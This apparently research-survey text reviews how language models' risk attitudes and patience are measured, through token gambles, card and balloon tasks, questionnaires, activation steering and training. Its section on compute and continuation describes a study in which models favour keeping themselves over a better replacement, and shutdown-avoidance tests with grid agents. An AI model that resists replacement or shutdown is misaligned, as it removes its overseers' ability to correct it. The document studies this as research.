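Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 became more cautious when their own tokens determined how many GPU cores they would receive. Gemini 3.8 Flash did not, but it became more cautious when a person's tokens were worth money. Claude Sonnet 5 stayed risk-neutral about its own computing power but became more cautious about another AI's. GPT-5.6 Sol did not change in any version. Across the nine models, risk attitude changed reliably in 20 of the 42 usable comparisons when the tokens were given a meaning, and 18 of those changes were toward caution.

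GPT-5.6 Sol's attitude to risk therefore carries over from meaningless tokens to computing power. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues suspect that newer models are often consistent because they calculate the average payoff and ignore what it could be used for. GPT-5.6 Sol did not always do this, since its certainty equivalent was about 8% below the average payoff when gambles averaged $10 million.

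These results don't provide a γ for computing power, because the prompts left out how many GPU cores a token would bring and how many the model already had. Suppose a model values an even chance of 20 cores or nothing the same as nine cores for certain. Its γ is 0.13 if it has no other cores and about 2.2 if it already has 100.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not separate dislike of risk from having little use for more cores. To separate the two, a researcher could ask the model how valuable different numbers of cores would be when no gamble is involved, or describe work that grows in proportion to the cores available.

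*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) sets a the training target for risk aversion that covers computing power. The trained model is meant to assign x dollars a utility of −exp(−0.01x), which makes an even chance of $100 or nothing worth about $38. A model can apply this rule to computing power only after putting a dollar value on it. Since the researchers choose the risk parameter, it does not show the model's risk attitude before training.

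### Measuring patience about compute and continuation

The method Mazeika and colleagues used to measure how models discount money could also measure a model's discount rate, k, for computing power. A researcher would offer the model a choice between 1,000 GPU-hours now and a larger number later. The prompt should state that the model can't sell or save the hours, and that useful work will keep arriving at the same rate. Asking the model how many later hours are worth as much as 1,000 now would test whether its stated values imply the same k as its choices.

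To measure patience about continued operation, the researcher could offer a choice between a one-day shutdown now and a longer one that starts in a year. If each day of shutdown is equally bad, a model with a k of 0.01 per day would accept a later shutdown of up to 4.65 days to avoid the one-day shutdown now, while a model that does not discount would accept only one day. To measure risk attitude, the researcher could offer a choice between a guaranteed ten-day shutdown and a gamble with equal chances of no shutdown and a 20-day shutdown.

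The prompt would also have to specify what is being shut down. Hung cites a distinction between a model, a single running instance of it and the persona it adopts. An instance might end with the conversation anyway, while the model keeps running elsewhere, so answers about one may not apply to the others.

Some studies measure whether models favour their own continuation, but not how they value time. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a model plays either the current AI system or its candidate replacement, and recommends whether to make the switch. The paper counts how often a model recommends keeping the current system when it plays that system, but replacing it when it plays the candidate. This bias was strongest when the candidate performed less than 2% better than the current system.

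This gives a rate of reversals, which could be high whether or not the model discounts the future. Finding the smallest improvement for which a model accepts its own replacement would measure how much it values continuing. Repeating the question with later replacement dates would show how that value changes with delay.

Not every agent needs a discount rate for its own continuation. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who train agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. The goal is an agent that chooses at random between a longer and a shorter history, and so has no reason to resist shutdown. In the tests the paper describes, the agents moved around a grid and could press buttons that postponed their shutdown.

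Such an agent would choose the longer history half the time whatever two lengths were on offer, so titration could give a misleading result. A researcher who saw the even split at one pair of lengths might conclude that the agent valued them equally and calculate a k from them. Researchers should first check that the agent's choices change with the lengths on offer.

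## What models say about risk and patience against what they do

How a language model describes its attitude to risk predicts little about the risks it takes in a game. The two match better when researchers ask about the exact behaviour they are about to test, but for risk the match remains weak. Much of the "behaviour" in this research consists of answers to hypothetical questions. For patience, nobody appears to have compared what a model says about waiting with how long it waits in a task.

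### Pumping a balloon

Psychologists often measure risk-taking with games. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of an imaginary balloon adds money to a pot. After every pump, the player can take the pot or pump again. If the balloon bursts, the player loses the pot and moves on to the next balloon. Players who pump more count as taking more risk.

Suppose that each pump adds $1 and that the balloon is equally likely to burst on any pump from the first to the 20th. A player who plans to stop after n pumps has a (20 − n)/20 chance of collecting n dollars, so the average winnings are

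n(20 − n)/20

A risk-neutral player should stop at ten pumps, where the expected payoff is highest. A player with a risk parameter (γ) of 0.5 should stop at seven. But players usually have to learn the odds by watching balloons burst, so someone who stops at seven may be cautious or may have misjudged the odds.

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) gave this game to 35 models, all now several generations old. The models tended either to take no risks or to risk everything every time. Llama 2 70B and its chat version behaved in opposite ways but got the same score.

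A risk parameter can't explain either extreme. The pot is empty before the first pump, so a player who refuses to pump passes up a chance to win money with nothing to lose. A player who always pumps until the balloon bursts is certain to win nothing. These models probably misunderstood the game, so their results are weak evidence about their attitude to risk. In people, by contrast, scores on the balloon task correlate with answers to questionnaires about risk-taking.

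### Turning over cards

In the Columbia Card Task, the player sees 32 cards face down and decides how many to turn over. Most cards win points, but a few lose a large number. Under the usual rules, the player knows how many bad cards there are and what each kind of card is worth, and the round ends at the first bad card. In some versions the player decides after each card whether to continue, while in others the player chooses the total in advance.

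Suppose one of the 32 cards loses 250 points and each of the others wins 10. After a player turns over six winning cards, 25 winning cards and the losing card remain, so turning over a seventh gains nothing on average. A risk-neutral player should stop at six or seven cards, and a cautious player should stop sooner. If each winning card is worth 30 points instead, the risk-neutral player should stop at 23 cards.

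The card task separates caution from ignorance better than the balloon task because the player knows the odds. But it still requires the player to respond to those odds. A model that always turned over ten cards would look bold in the first example and cautious in the second.

### Personality questionnaires and the card task

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models two questionnaires and then tested their behaviour. The questionnaires measured the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, and self-regulation, or self-control in pursuit of goals. The behavioural tests included the card task and measures of social bias, honesty and sycophancy (giving in to a user's opinion). Each model took every test 27 times, with different system prompts, temperatures and random seeds.

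In people, extraversion goes with taking more risk and self-regulation with taking less. Han and colleagues tested whether the models showed these and similar links between traits and behaviour. About 24% of the links tested were statistically significant. Chance alone should make only about 5% significant, so some of the links were probably real. But only 52% of the significant links went in the same direction as in people, close to the 50% expected by chance.

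Larger models did somewhat better. The links went in the human direction 64% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, although only Qwen's result was clearly better than chance.

These results don't show that the models lack an attitude to risk. Broad personality traits also predict specific behaviour poorly in people, with correlations rarely above 0.20. A questionnaire about talkativeness and self-control could fail to predict how many cards a model turns over even if the model played the same way every time.

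### Asking about the card task itself

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, replaced questions about broad traits with questions about the behaviour they were going to test. For the card task, they asked whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully. These questions come from the theory of planned behaviour, which psychologists use to predict people's behaviour from their attitudes and intentions. People's intentions correlate with their later behaviour at about 0.47.

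The researchers tested 11 models on the card task, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. The honesty test measured how much a model's confidence in its answers changed on review, and the implicit bias test checked whether the model linked social groups with stereotypes. The task sometimes came in the same conversation as the questionnaire, so the model could see its earlier answers, and sometimes in a new one.

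The table gives the correlation between self-report and behaviour in both conditions. The last two columns show how consistent self-reports and behaviour each were across conditions.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Self-report with itself | Behaviour with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card task | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
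| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the match between the model's answers and its behaviour disappeared when the model could no longer see the questionnaire. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire had influenced the behaviour. Asking a model about following a strategy can work like a mild instruction to follow it.

The results don't support the same conclusion about risk. The drop from 0.22 to 0.12 on the card task was small enough to be chance, and the match was poor in both conditions. Even at 0.22, a model's stated intentions accounted for only about 5% of the variation in its card play.

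Unreliable measurements explain part of the poor match. If two measurements correlate with themselves at 0.23 and 0.41, the correlation between them should be at most about √(0.23 × 0.41), or 0.31, even when the underlying attitudes agree perfectly. The card task's correlation of 0.12 is well below that limit, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. For honesty, the same rough calculation gives a limit of 0.60, which is close to the actual correlation of 0.53.

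The correlation also varied widely between models. Claude 4.5 Haiku's overall correlation was 0.75 within one conversation and 0.65 across two, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 0.38 to 0.66. The other nine models showed no reliable positive correlation across conversations, including Qwen3 235B, whose correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. The correlation was therefore limited to one conversation for most of these models, but not all. These figures combine all four tasks, so they do not show that Claude or Llama accurately predicted its own card play.

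### What these correlations leave out

Kocielnik and colleagues calculated each correlation within a single model. They varied the system prompt, temperature and random seed, and used one questionnaire about avoiding losses and another about seeking gains. Each correlation shows whether a model took more risk in the conditions where it reported bolder intentions.

Correlation can miss a perfectly consistent model. If a model always says it will play carefully and always turns over five cards, neither number varies, so no correlation can be computed. Correlation can also be high when a model describes itself badly. For example, a model might call itself very cautious and turn over 20 cards, then call itself slightly less cautious and turn over 22.

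A developer choosing between models also needs to know whether the models that describe themselves as more cautious take less risk. Ouyang and colleagues compared 50 models and found that those describing themselves as more cautious made safer choices on some tests but not on others. If the true correlation between self-described caution and safer choices were 0.3, a researcher would need about 85 models for an 80% chance of detecting it.

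### General principles and specific scenarios

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compares the principles that a model endorses with its choices in written scenarios. The researchers wrote 23 general yes-or-no questions, six about risk, and asked each in ten wordings. They then gave the models specific cases with two options. In a case about an investment, one option might follow the principle of avoiding risk and the other the principle of maximising the average return.

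They measured the gap as

D = |P(A in the scenarios) − P(A in general)|

where P(A) is how often the model favours principle A. If a model endorses caution in every general question but chooses the cautious option in only 60% of scenarios, D is 0.4. On the risk questions, the average was 0.47 for GPT-4.1 and 0.26 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4.1's gaps ranged from 0.17 to 1.00, which means that on one question it completely reversed its stated principle.

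A gap of this kind can arise even when a chooser describes itself accurately. For example, a chooser with γ = 0.5 values a coin flip between $50 and $150 at about $93 and truthfully calls itself risk-averse. It takes the flip over a certain $90 but turns it down for a certain $95. If half the scenarios offer $90 and half offer $95, it picks the certain sum half the time and D is 0.5, although its risk parameter never changed.

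Some of the general questions are also about other people's preferences rather than the model's own. One is whether people care more about looks than money when they choose a partner. In the matching scenario, the model plays Peter and says which of two women he likes. A model could answer both accurately without any view of its own.

### Allowing a model to answer "depends"

The size of the gap also depends on which answers the researcher allows. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan and colleagues ranked 16 values twice for each of 24 models, first from the model's abstract comparisons and then from its choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas where the values conflict. They calculated the rank correlation between the two.

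The correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2 when the model had to choose every time, and about 0.7 when it could answer "Depends" or "Equal Preference" to the abstract questions. Mahajan and colleagues left these neutral answers out of the rankings, which removed the comparisons where the model had no clear preference. Forcing the model to choose had apparently caused much of the original mismatch.

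But when models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, many of their correlations fell to around zero or below. This is weaker evidence of a contradiction than it seems, because some rankings may rest on very few answers. Mahajan and colleagues excluded only models that were neutral more than 99% of the time, so a model that picked a side in just 2% of the dilemmas would still have been included. That would leave 60 answers from which to rank 16 values, few enough that almost any correlation could arise by chance.

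None of the 16 values concerns patience or dislike of risk, but the same method would work for both. A model might choose $100 today over anything below $110 in 30 days, wait for anything above $130, and answer "depends" for amounts in between. Its discount rate (k) would be a range, from about 0.003 to 0.01 per day. Forcing the model to choose would reduce this range to a single number, which might change with the wording or the order of the options.

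A model's choices in these dilemmas are hypothetical, like those in Gu and colleagues' scenarios, so both studies compare two kinds of stated preference.

### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models how bad it is to miss an illness compared with diagnosing one that isn't there, and how bad it is to put off the decision. Separately, they gave the models patient cases and asked for the probability of illness and a decision. They then worked out which weights on missed illness, false diagnosis and delay would best explain those decisions.

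Suppose a model says that missing an illness is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and that deferring is half as bad as a false alarm. If the chance of illness is p, the average costs are

- 1 − p for diagnosing the illness
- 10p for ruling it out
- 0.5 for deferring

A model that followed these costs would rule out the illness when p is below 5%, diagnose it when p is above 50%, and otherwise defer. If its decisions instead implied that a missed illness was only three times as bad as a false alarm, it would rule out the illness when p is below about 17%. For a patient with a 10% chance of illness, the model would defer under the stated costs but rule out the illness under the implied ones.

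The next table shows how often each set of costs led to the decision that the model actually made.

| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs fitted to its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% |

The fitted costs have an advantage, because Yamin and colleagues chose them to match the decisions. Even so, 24% is poor with only three possible decisions. All four models also overstated how much worse they treated a missed illness than a false alarm.

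Adding each model's own probability estimate to its prompt made the models defer less often and changed their implied costs. The newly fitted costs matched 85% to 100% of their decisions, so the models had become more consistent.

These costs measure which mistake a model treats as worse. They are not a risk parameter, and the calculation assumes that the model minimises the average cost. The decisions had no consequences for any patient or for the model.

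### Choosing a task and then doing it

In a few experiments, the model has to live with its choice. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, offered 20 models pairs of tasks and made them carry out the ones they chose. They ran three versions:

- **Length.** The model chooses between a shorter and a longer version of one task, such as converting 5 or 10 temperatures, or 80 or 160.
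- **Questions.** The model picks one of two questions to answer. Most came from the website Quora, and the rest were questions designed to produce the kind of text that models write when they can write anything.
- **Jobs.** The model picks one of two work assignments from nine sectors of the economy, then begins work. Wang and colleagues cut the work short to save money, but the models didn't know this when they chose.

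The models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the person asking would not want to hear. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones.

To compare models, Wang and colleagues ranked the ten types of question and the nine job sectors by how much each model preferred them. The typical rank correlation between two models was about 0.79 for question types and 0.5 to 0.6 for sectors. A correlation of 0.6 across nine sectors could easily be chance for a single pair of models, but a typical correlation that high across all 190 pairs of the 20 models suggests real agreement, although some pairs showed almost none.

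These figures measure agreement between different models, not whether a model's choices match the answers it would give in a questionnaire. The correlation could be high even if every model described its preferences wrongly.

The tasks involve effort rather than risk or delay. A model that prefers to convert five temperatures instead of ten isn't giving up a larger reward later, so its preference isn't evidence of impatience. The outcome is also certain, since the model gets the task it picks.

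The method could be extended to both. To measure patience, a researcher could offer 20 conversions now or a larger number after ten other tasks. If converting each temperature is equally unpleasant and the model switches at 30, it discounts at

(30/20 − 1)/10 = 0.05 per task

To measure risk attitude, the researcher could offer a model a choice between 20 conversions for certain and a coin flip between 10 and 30. Asking the same model beforehand which it would choose would allow a direct comparison of what it says with what it does. Whether having to write more text matters to a model is an open question, but the choice would at least determine what the model does next.

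### Gambling with points and waiting for a better offer

In some games, such as the Cambridge Gambling Task, an early choice affects how much the player has left later. The player sees ten boxes in two colours, guesses the colour of the box that hides a token and bets part of their points on the guess. The mix of colours shows the odds. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that people bet much more when the odds improved, but the models' bets changed less. GPT generally bet less than half of its points.

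Steady bets may look like a stable attitude to risk, but they don't imply a stable risk parameter. For someone who counts only the points in the game, a bet of share f at a winning probability p implies

γ = ln(p/(1 − p)) / ln((1 + f)/(1 − f))

To keep the same γ, a player has to change their bet as the odds change. A player with γ = 1 would bet 20% of their points when the chance of winning is 60%, and 80% when it is 90%. A player who always bets 40% has a γ of 0.48 in the first case and 2.6 in the second.

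Job search is the nearest equivalent for patience. The player receives one offer at a time and can accept it or wait for the next. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work that uses models' choices in such a search to estimate how steeply they discount future rewards.

Suppose each offer is a single payment, equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000, and the player can search for as long as they like. A risk-neutral player who values a payment one round later at 90% of the same payment now should accept anything above about $627. At 99%, the player should hold out for about $868. The lowest offer a model accepts therefore gives an estimate of its patience.

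However, waiting in this game is also a gamble, because the next offer may be worse. A patient but cautious player might accept $650, just as an impatient one would. To separate patience from caution, a researcher could add rounds in which the player knows the future offers in advance, such as $600 now or $700 three rounds later. The researcher could then compare the model's choices with what it says about its patience in a separate conversation. No published study appears to have done this, or to have compared a model's answers to a risk questionnaire with how it spends a limited budget during a long task. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues leave to future research the question of whether answers about simple gambles predict how models behave as agents.

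### Three reasons for a gap

The simplest explanation is that the model has no stable attitude. If so, its behaviour in one test should not predict its behaviour when researchers repeat the test under slightly different conditions. Sycophancy in the experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues fits this explanation, with a correlation of −0.02 between a model's behaviour in one kind of conversation and in the other. Card play is less clear, because its correlation of 0.41 suggests some stability.

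A format effect would instead produce repeatable results on both the questionnaire and the task, but the two results would disagree. The medical experiment looks more like this, since the models consistently overstated how bad it is to miss an illness and changed their decisions when the prompt contained a probability. A questionnaire and a game may also put a model in different internal states. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) investigated this possibility by altering those states directly.

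Finally, a model's stated attitude and its choices may concern different people. A questionnaire asks how much risk "you" are willing to take, while a task may involve a user's money. In the token gambles by Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, five of nine models were more cautious for a person than for themselves. GLM-5.2, for example, was risk-neutral for itself, but for a person it accepted about 8.3 guaranteed tokens instead of a gamble worth ten on average. A researcher who asked about its own attitude and then watched it choose for a user would find it inconsistent, even if it had one steady attitude for itself and another for users.

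This can't explain every gap. GPT-5.6 Sol made the same choices for itself and for a person, so any mismatch between what it says and what it does would need another cause. In the medical experiment, the stated costs and the decisions concerned the same kinds of patient.

One experiment could distinguish the three explanations. A researcher would ask a model how many cards it would turn over and then have it play, both for its own points and for a user's. Every test would use a new conversation and the same payoffs and odds. Repeating each test many times and comparing the average number of cards turned over would avoid the problem with correlations within one model.

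| Explanation | Same test repeated under small changes | Question and game, same beneficiary | Question about the model, game for a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stable attitude | Results differ | No reliable match | No reliable match |
| Format effect | Results agree | Results differ | Results differ |
| Concern for the user's interests | Results agree | Results agree | Results differ |

More than one explanation may apply to the same model. For example, a model might state that it would turn over ten cards for itself and eight for a user, but turn over seven and five when it plays. The format (stating a choice or playing) then accounts for a difference of three cards, and the beneficiary (the model or the user) accounts for a difference of two.

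## Changing a risk attitude in one place and looking for it in another

If a single risk attitude determines both a model's questionnaire answers and its choices, making the model more risk-seeking in one format should also make it more risk-seeking in the other. Correlations are a weak test of this because rating habits and noise also affect them, so some researchers have altered the models and measured what else changed. In four small models, alterations that made a model describe itself as a risk-taker hardly affected its choices in two games. Training models on lotteries had wider effects, but mostly on other questions about money.

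### Steering a model from the inside

Kocielnik and colleagues had already found that models' stated intentions hardly predicted their play in the card task. They followed this with an experiment in activation steering, the technique that Mráz and Shenk used to change a model's patience. At each layer of processing, a model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A steering direction is usually the average difference between the activations for bold texts and those for cautious ones, and the researchers add it while the model answers a different question:

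h′ = h + α · σ · v

Here h is the original activations, v is the direction scaled to a length of 1, and σ is how much the model's activations normally vary along v. The dose, α, was 1 in the main experiment. Kocielnik and colleagues ran each test with the direction added and with it subtracted, and measured the effect as the difference in score. They altered the activations in the same way for questionnaires and games.

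They built directions in nine ways, from four kinds of source:

- **Task instructions (two ways).** One contrasts commands to take maximum risks with commands to be extremely cautious. The other contrasts intentions to follow a gain-seeking or a loss-averse strategy.
- **The model's own choices (two ways).** These use no bold or cautious text. The researchers compare the model's activations in games where it tends to turn over many cards with those in games where it turns over few.
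- **Descriptions of risk-takers (three ways).** These describe people who take risks in several areas of life, people who seek thrills, or a "risk-seeking and bold" character whose replies the model writes.
- **Personality profiles (two ways).** These describe the Big Five traits that go with risk-taking in people, such as high extraversion and low conscientiousness, without mentioning risk.

The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Ministral 3 8B. Each took the card and balloon tasks, a 44-item Big Five inventory scored for the same risk-taking profile, and the 30-item version of DOSPERT.

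In the card task, the model says in advance how many of the 32 cards it would turn over. The researchers read the probability of each possible answer and calculated

score = ln( P(more than 16 cards) / P(16 cards or fewer) )

This score can change even when the model's most likely answer does not. For example, a rise from −6 to −4 means that the chance of turning over more than half the cards goes from 0.2% to 1.8%. Because the measure is so sensitive, a null result is more convincing, but a positive result may reflect little change in how the model plays. The model also never turns over a card or loses any points, so what Kocielnik and colleagues call behaviour is a stated preference rather than an enacted choice.

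Almost any change to a model's activations will shift its answers a little. To measure how much, the researchers also steered each model with eight random directions. If the shifts from random directions have a standard deviation of 0.1, a shift that is 0.5 away from their average is an effect of five control standard deviations. The researchers counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 control standard deviations from the random average and moved the score the intended way. They averaged each effect over 20 conditions, which varied the layers, how the direction was built and the role the model played, such as a makeup artist or a software developer.

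### Which answers moved

The table gives the median effects in control standard deviations.

| Source of the direction | Games | Questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 on the Big Five, 33.4 on DOSPERT |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The researchers got five directions from the descriptions and profiles, and tested each on four models with two games and two questionnaires. This gave 40 game cases and 40 questionnaire cases. The directions had a clear effect in 31 of the questionnaire cases and in none of the game cases.

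Some of the 31 are unsurprising, since a description of someone's personality should change the answers to a personality inventory. But the personality profiles also raised DOSPERT scores, and the descriptions of risk-takers changed the Big Five scores, so a stated attitude to risk carried over from one questionnaire to another. A habit of giving high ratings could raise DOSPERT scores, but it should largely cancel out on the Big Five inventory, which reverses 16 of its items.

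The DOSPERT results are the least certain. Kocielnik and colleagues warn that random directions are a poor baseline for DOSPERT, because the models most affected by random directions are not those most affected by the other directions. In one comparison in their appendix, two of the three descriptions of risk-takers affected DOSPERT no more than random directions did.

Directions built from the model's own choices had a clear effect in all 16 game cases, but they hardly worked outside the game they came from, keeping only 7% of their effect on the other game. One direction built from the card task changed the card score by 0.85 and the balloon score by 0.12. The matching direction from the balloon task changed the balloon score by 1.63 and the card score by 0.03. The experiment therefore found no general boldness that carried over between the two games.

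These directions may represent favourable odds rather than an attitude to risk. The card games used to build them differed in their odds and payoffs, and a player with a fixed attitude to risk turns over more cards when the odds are better. A model steered with such a direction might therefore turn over more cards because it treats the game as safer, with no change in its attitude to risk.

At doses from 0.5 to 8, the average effect of the descriptions and profiles on the games stayed within the range of the random directions. A few individual cases fell outside that range at higher doses, but some of these had the opposite of the intended effect. For example, three directions that should have made Qwen bolder made it more cautious in the card task.

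The same descriptions may have more influence when a model reads them as prompts. The thrill-seeker description, used as a prompt, changed choices in the games about 14 times as much as steering did at the highest dose. But the games typically accounted for only about 15% of the total change caused by prompting with descriptions and profiles, compared with about half for task instructions. Telling a model that it loves risk may therefore make it play somewhat more boldly, but it changes what the model says about itself much more.

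### Bold instructions and large numbers

Task instructions seem to be the exception, with clear effects in 11 of 16 game cases and 24 of 32 questionnaire cases. But telling a model to take risks in the card task also tells it to give a large number. To separate the two, Kocielnik and colleagues built 12 more directions from surface features of the tests. One contrasted "always turn over many cards" with "few cards", and another contrasted choosing large and small numbers in general. Others captured the rating format or agreement with questionnaire items.

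They then removed whatever each steering direction shared with these 12 surface features. In two dimensions, if the direction is (3, 4) and the surface feature lies along the first axis, removing it leaves (0, 4). After this step, the directions built from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect on the games. The directions built from the task instructions kept 32%, which was too small to distinguish from the effect of random directions at any dose. On the questionnaires, those from the instructions kept about two thirds of their effect.

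The appendix also gives a figure of 14% for the games. The 32% comes from averaging the shares kept, with more weight on the more precise ones, while the 14% comes from comparing total effects. The two methods can give different results. For example, if one direction has an effect of 10 and keeps 1, and another has an effect of 2 and keeps 1, the average share kept is 30%, but together they keep only 2 of 12, or 17%.

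The direction for "many cards" changed the card score about one and a half times as much as the command to take maximum risks. This supports the view that the command works largely by pushing the model toward larger numbers. However, a player in this game takes more risk by turning over more cards, so removing the direction for large numbers may also remove part of a real change in risk-taking. A better test would ask the model how many cards to leave face down, because a bolder player would then give a smaller number.

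### Combining two directions

The directions that changed the games were nearly perpendicular to those that changed the questionnaires. This is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than it sounds, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. It does make it possible to combine them. Kocielnik and colleagues took a direction B, built from the model's own choices, and a direction S, built from a description or personality profile, and mixed them:

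v = (1 − w)·B ± w·S

They rescaled the result to a length of 1 and varied the weight w from 0.3 to 0.7. Adding v should make the model choose more boldly whether the sign is plus or minus. It should also make the model describe itself as bolder if the sign is plus and as more cautious if it is minus. Subtracting v should reverse these effects.

With the plus sign, the two scores moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. With the minus sign, they moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases (69% to 89% depending on the model). These figures count only the direction of each change, not its size. Two unrelated scores would move in opposite directions about half the time.

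Ministral was the hardest model to push into contradiction. It moved as intended 29 percentage points less often with the minus sign than with the plus sign, while Qwen showed no difference. Part of the difficulty came from B itself, which in some cases also shifted the questionnaire answers toward boldness. The rate of contradiction was about four percentage points lower for each additional control standard deviation of this side effect.

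The two kinds of answer are therefore only loosely connected in these models. The experiment shows that someone with access to a model's activations could make it sound more cautious on a questionnaire while it chose more boldly in a game. It does not show how often the two conflict in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the directions to produce a conflict.

### Training on lotteries

Unlike steering, training changes the model's weights. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen trained six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to choose between two lotteries as someone with a given utility function would. They used several utility functions, including three with constant relative risk aversion and risk parameters (γ) of 1, 0.71 and −5. Putting up to 40 example choices in the prompt had not brought the models' choices closer to those the functions predict. Training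 did, and the most effective method was direct preference optimisation, which makes the choice that fits the function more probable relative to the alternative.

The researchers then tested the trained models on new pairs of lotteries and on questions with four lotteries. The table shows how often the models' choices matched the target choices. The figures in brackets are the target function's own scores, which cannot reach 100% because the target choices include random noise.

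| Target γ | Value of a coin flip for $50 or $150 | Two lotteries | Four lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $87 | 85–92% (94%) | 73–79% (86%) |
| 0.71 | $90 | 86–94% (97%) | 77–83% (92%) |
| −5 | $134 | 94–98% (99.9%) | 79–86% (99.6%) |

Random choices among four lotteries would agree with the target 25% of the time, so a large part of the training carried over to the new format. But high agreement does not show that a model learned the right γ. When lotteries have very different average payoffs, a chooser who always takes the highest average will often agree with a mildly cautious one. A chooser with a γ of −5 nearly always picks the lottery with the largest prize, so a model could match it just by comparing the largest prizes.

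DOSPERT was a harder test because it uses ratings instead of choices and covers more than money. The model trained toward a γ of −5 gave the highest ratings for willingness to take financial risks. Differences between the trained models were smaller for social, recreational, health and ethical risks. So the trained attitude carried over from choices to ratings within finance, but much less to other domains. Wang, Li and Chen suggest this is because the training questions were all about money.

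The same model also rated the activities in DOSPERT as less risky than the other models did. Its ratings rose on one scale and fell on the other, which counts against the idea that training had simply taught it to prefer large numbers. But these results don't show whether the model became more tolerant of danger or perceived less of it. Comparing decisions at the same danger rating, as Sun and colleagues did, would help to separate these explanations.

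The trained attitude also appeared on a 13-item questionnaire about financial risk. That is an easier test because one item, a choice between $1,000 in cash and gambles for larger prizes, is much like the training questions. Kocielnik and colleagues cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which models trained on risky choices came to describe themselves as risk-seeking. Training may therefore link choices and self-descriptions where steering did not, although neither experiment both trained and steered the same model.

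### Training toward a portfolio risk parameter

Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B toward two values of the risk parameter β, which they had measured in portfolio choices. The untrained model had a β of 0.0091, and the targets were 0.0001, which is almost risk-neutral, and 0.0045. On portfolios that were not in the training data, they recovered values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. They write that both targets fall within the 95% confidence intervals. Based on their standard errors, both are just outside, though the differences are too small to matter in practice.

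Training also penalised the model for favouring an option because of its position, and both trained versions treated identical portfolios almost equally. Adding a bad third option still changed their preferences. The version with a β of 0.0045 was more sensitive to this than the untrained model, scoring 0.80 compared with 0.92 (lower scores mean more sensitivity).

These results show that a risk parameter can carry over to new numbers in the same question, but not that it carries over to a different question. Buchanan and Foster compared wordings only in untrained models, where the compact list lowered Llama's β almost as much as training it to be risk-neutral did. The trained versions would need the same comparison before anyone could rely on their β outside the original wording. Buchanan and Foster leave open whether these preferences persist in other domains or when a model reasons at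 length.

### Larger models, longer tasks and patience

All the models in these three experiments have 7 to 8 billion parameters, except for some of the untrained models that Buchanan and Foster measured. Steering requires access to a model's activations, which developers of the leading closed models do not provide. Results could differ for larger models, since Han and colleagues found that the links between questionnaires and behaviour looked more human in some of them.

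The measurements also come from single answers, mostly without reasoning. In a long task, a model's attitude could change after a loss, or a small bias could build up over many steps. Wang, Li and Chen found that reasoning models gave volatile answers on DOSPERT and often failed to reach a final answer, so they may be difficult to test this way.

For patience, the closest experiment is Mráz and Shenk's on Qwen3-32B. Their direction came from text about planning and carried over to hypothetical choices about money, whereas the descriptions of risk-takers hardly changed choices in the games. This could mean patience is more general than risk attitude in language models, but Mráz and Shenk also used a larger model, a different kind of text and questions about advice to a user.

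A closer comparison would steer one model with the planning direction and measure its discount rate (k) from its choices between payments, the present values it states, and its responses to known future offers in a job-search game. If a single discount rate applied to all three, a steering strength that halved k in the choices should also halve it in the stated values and the game.
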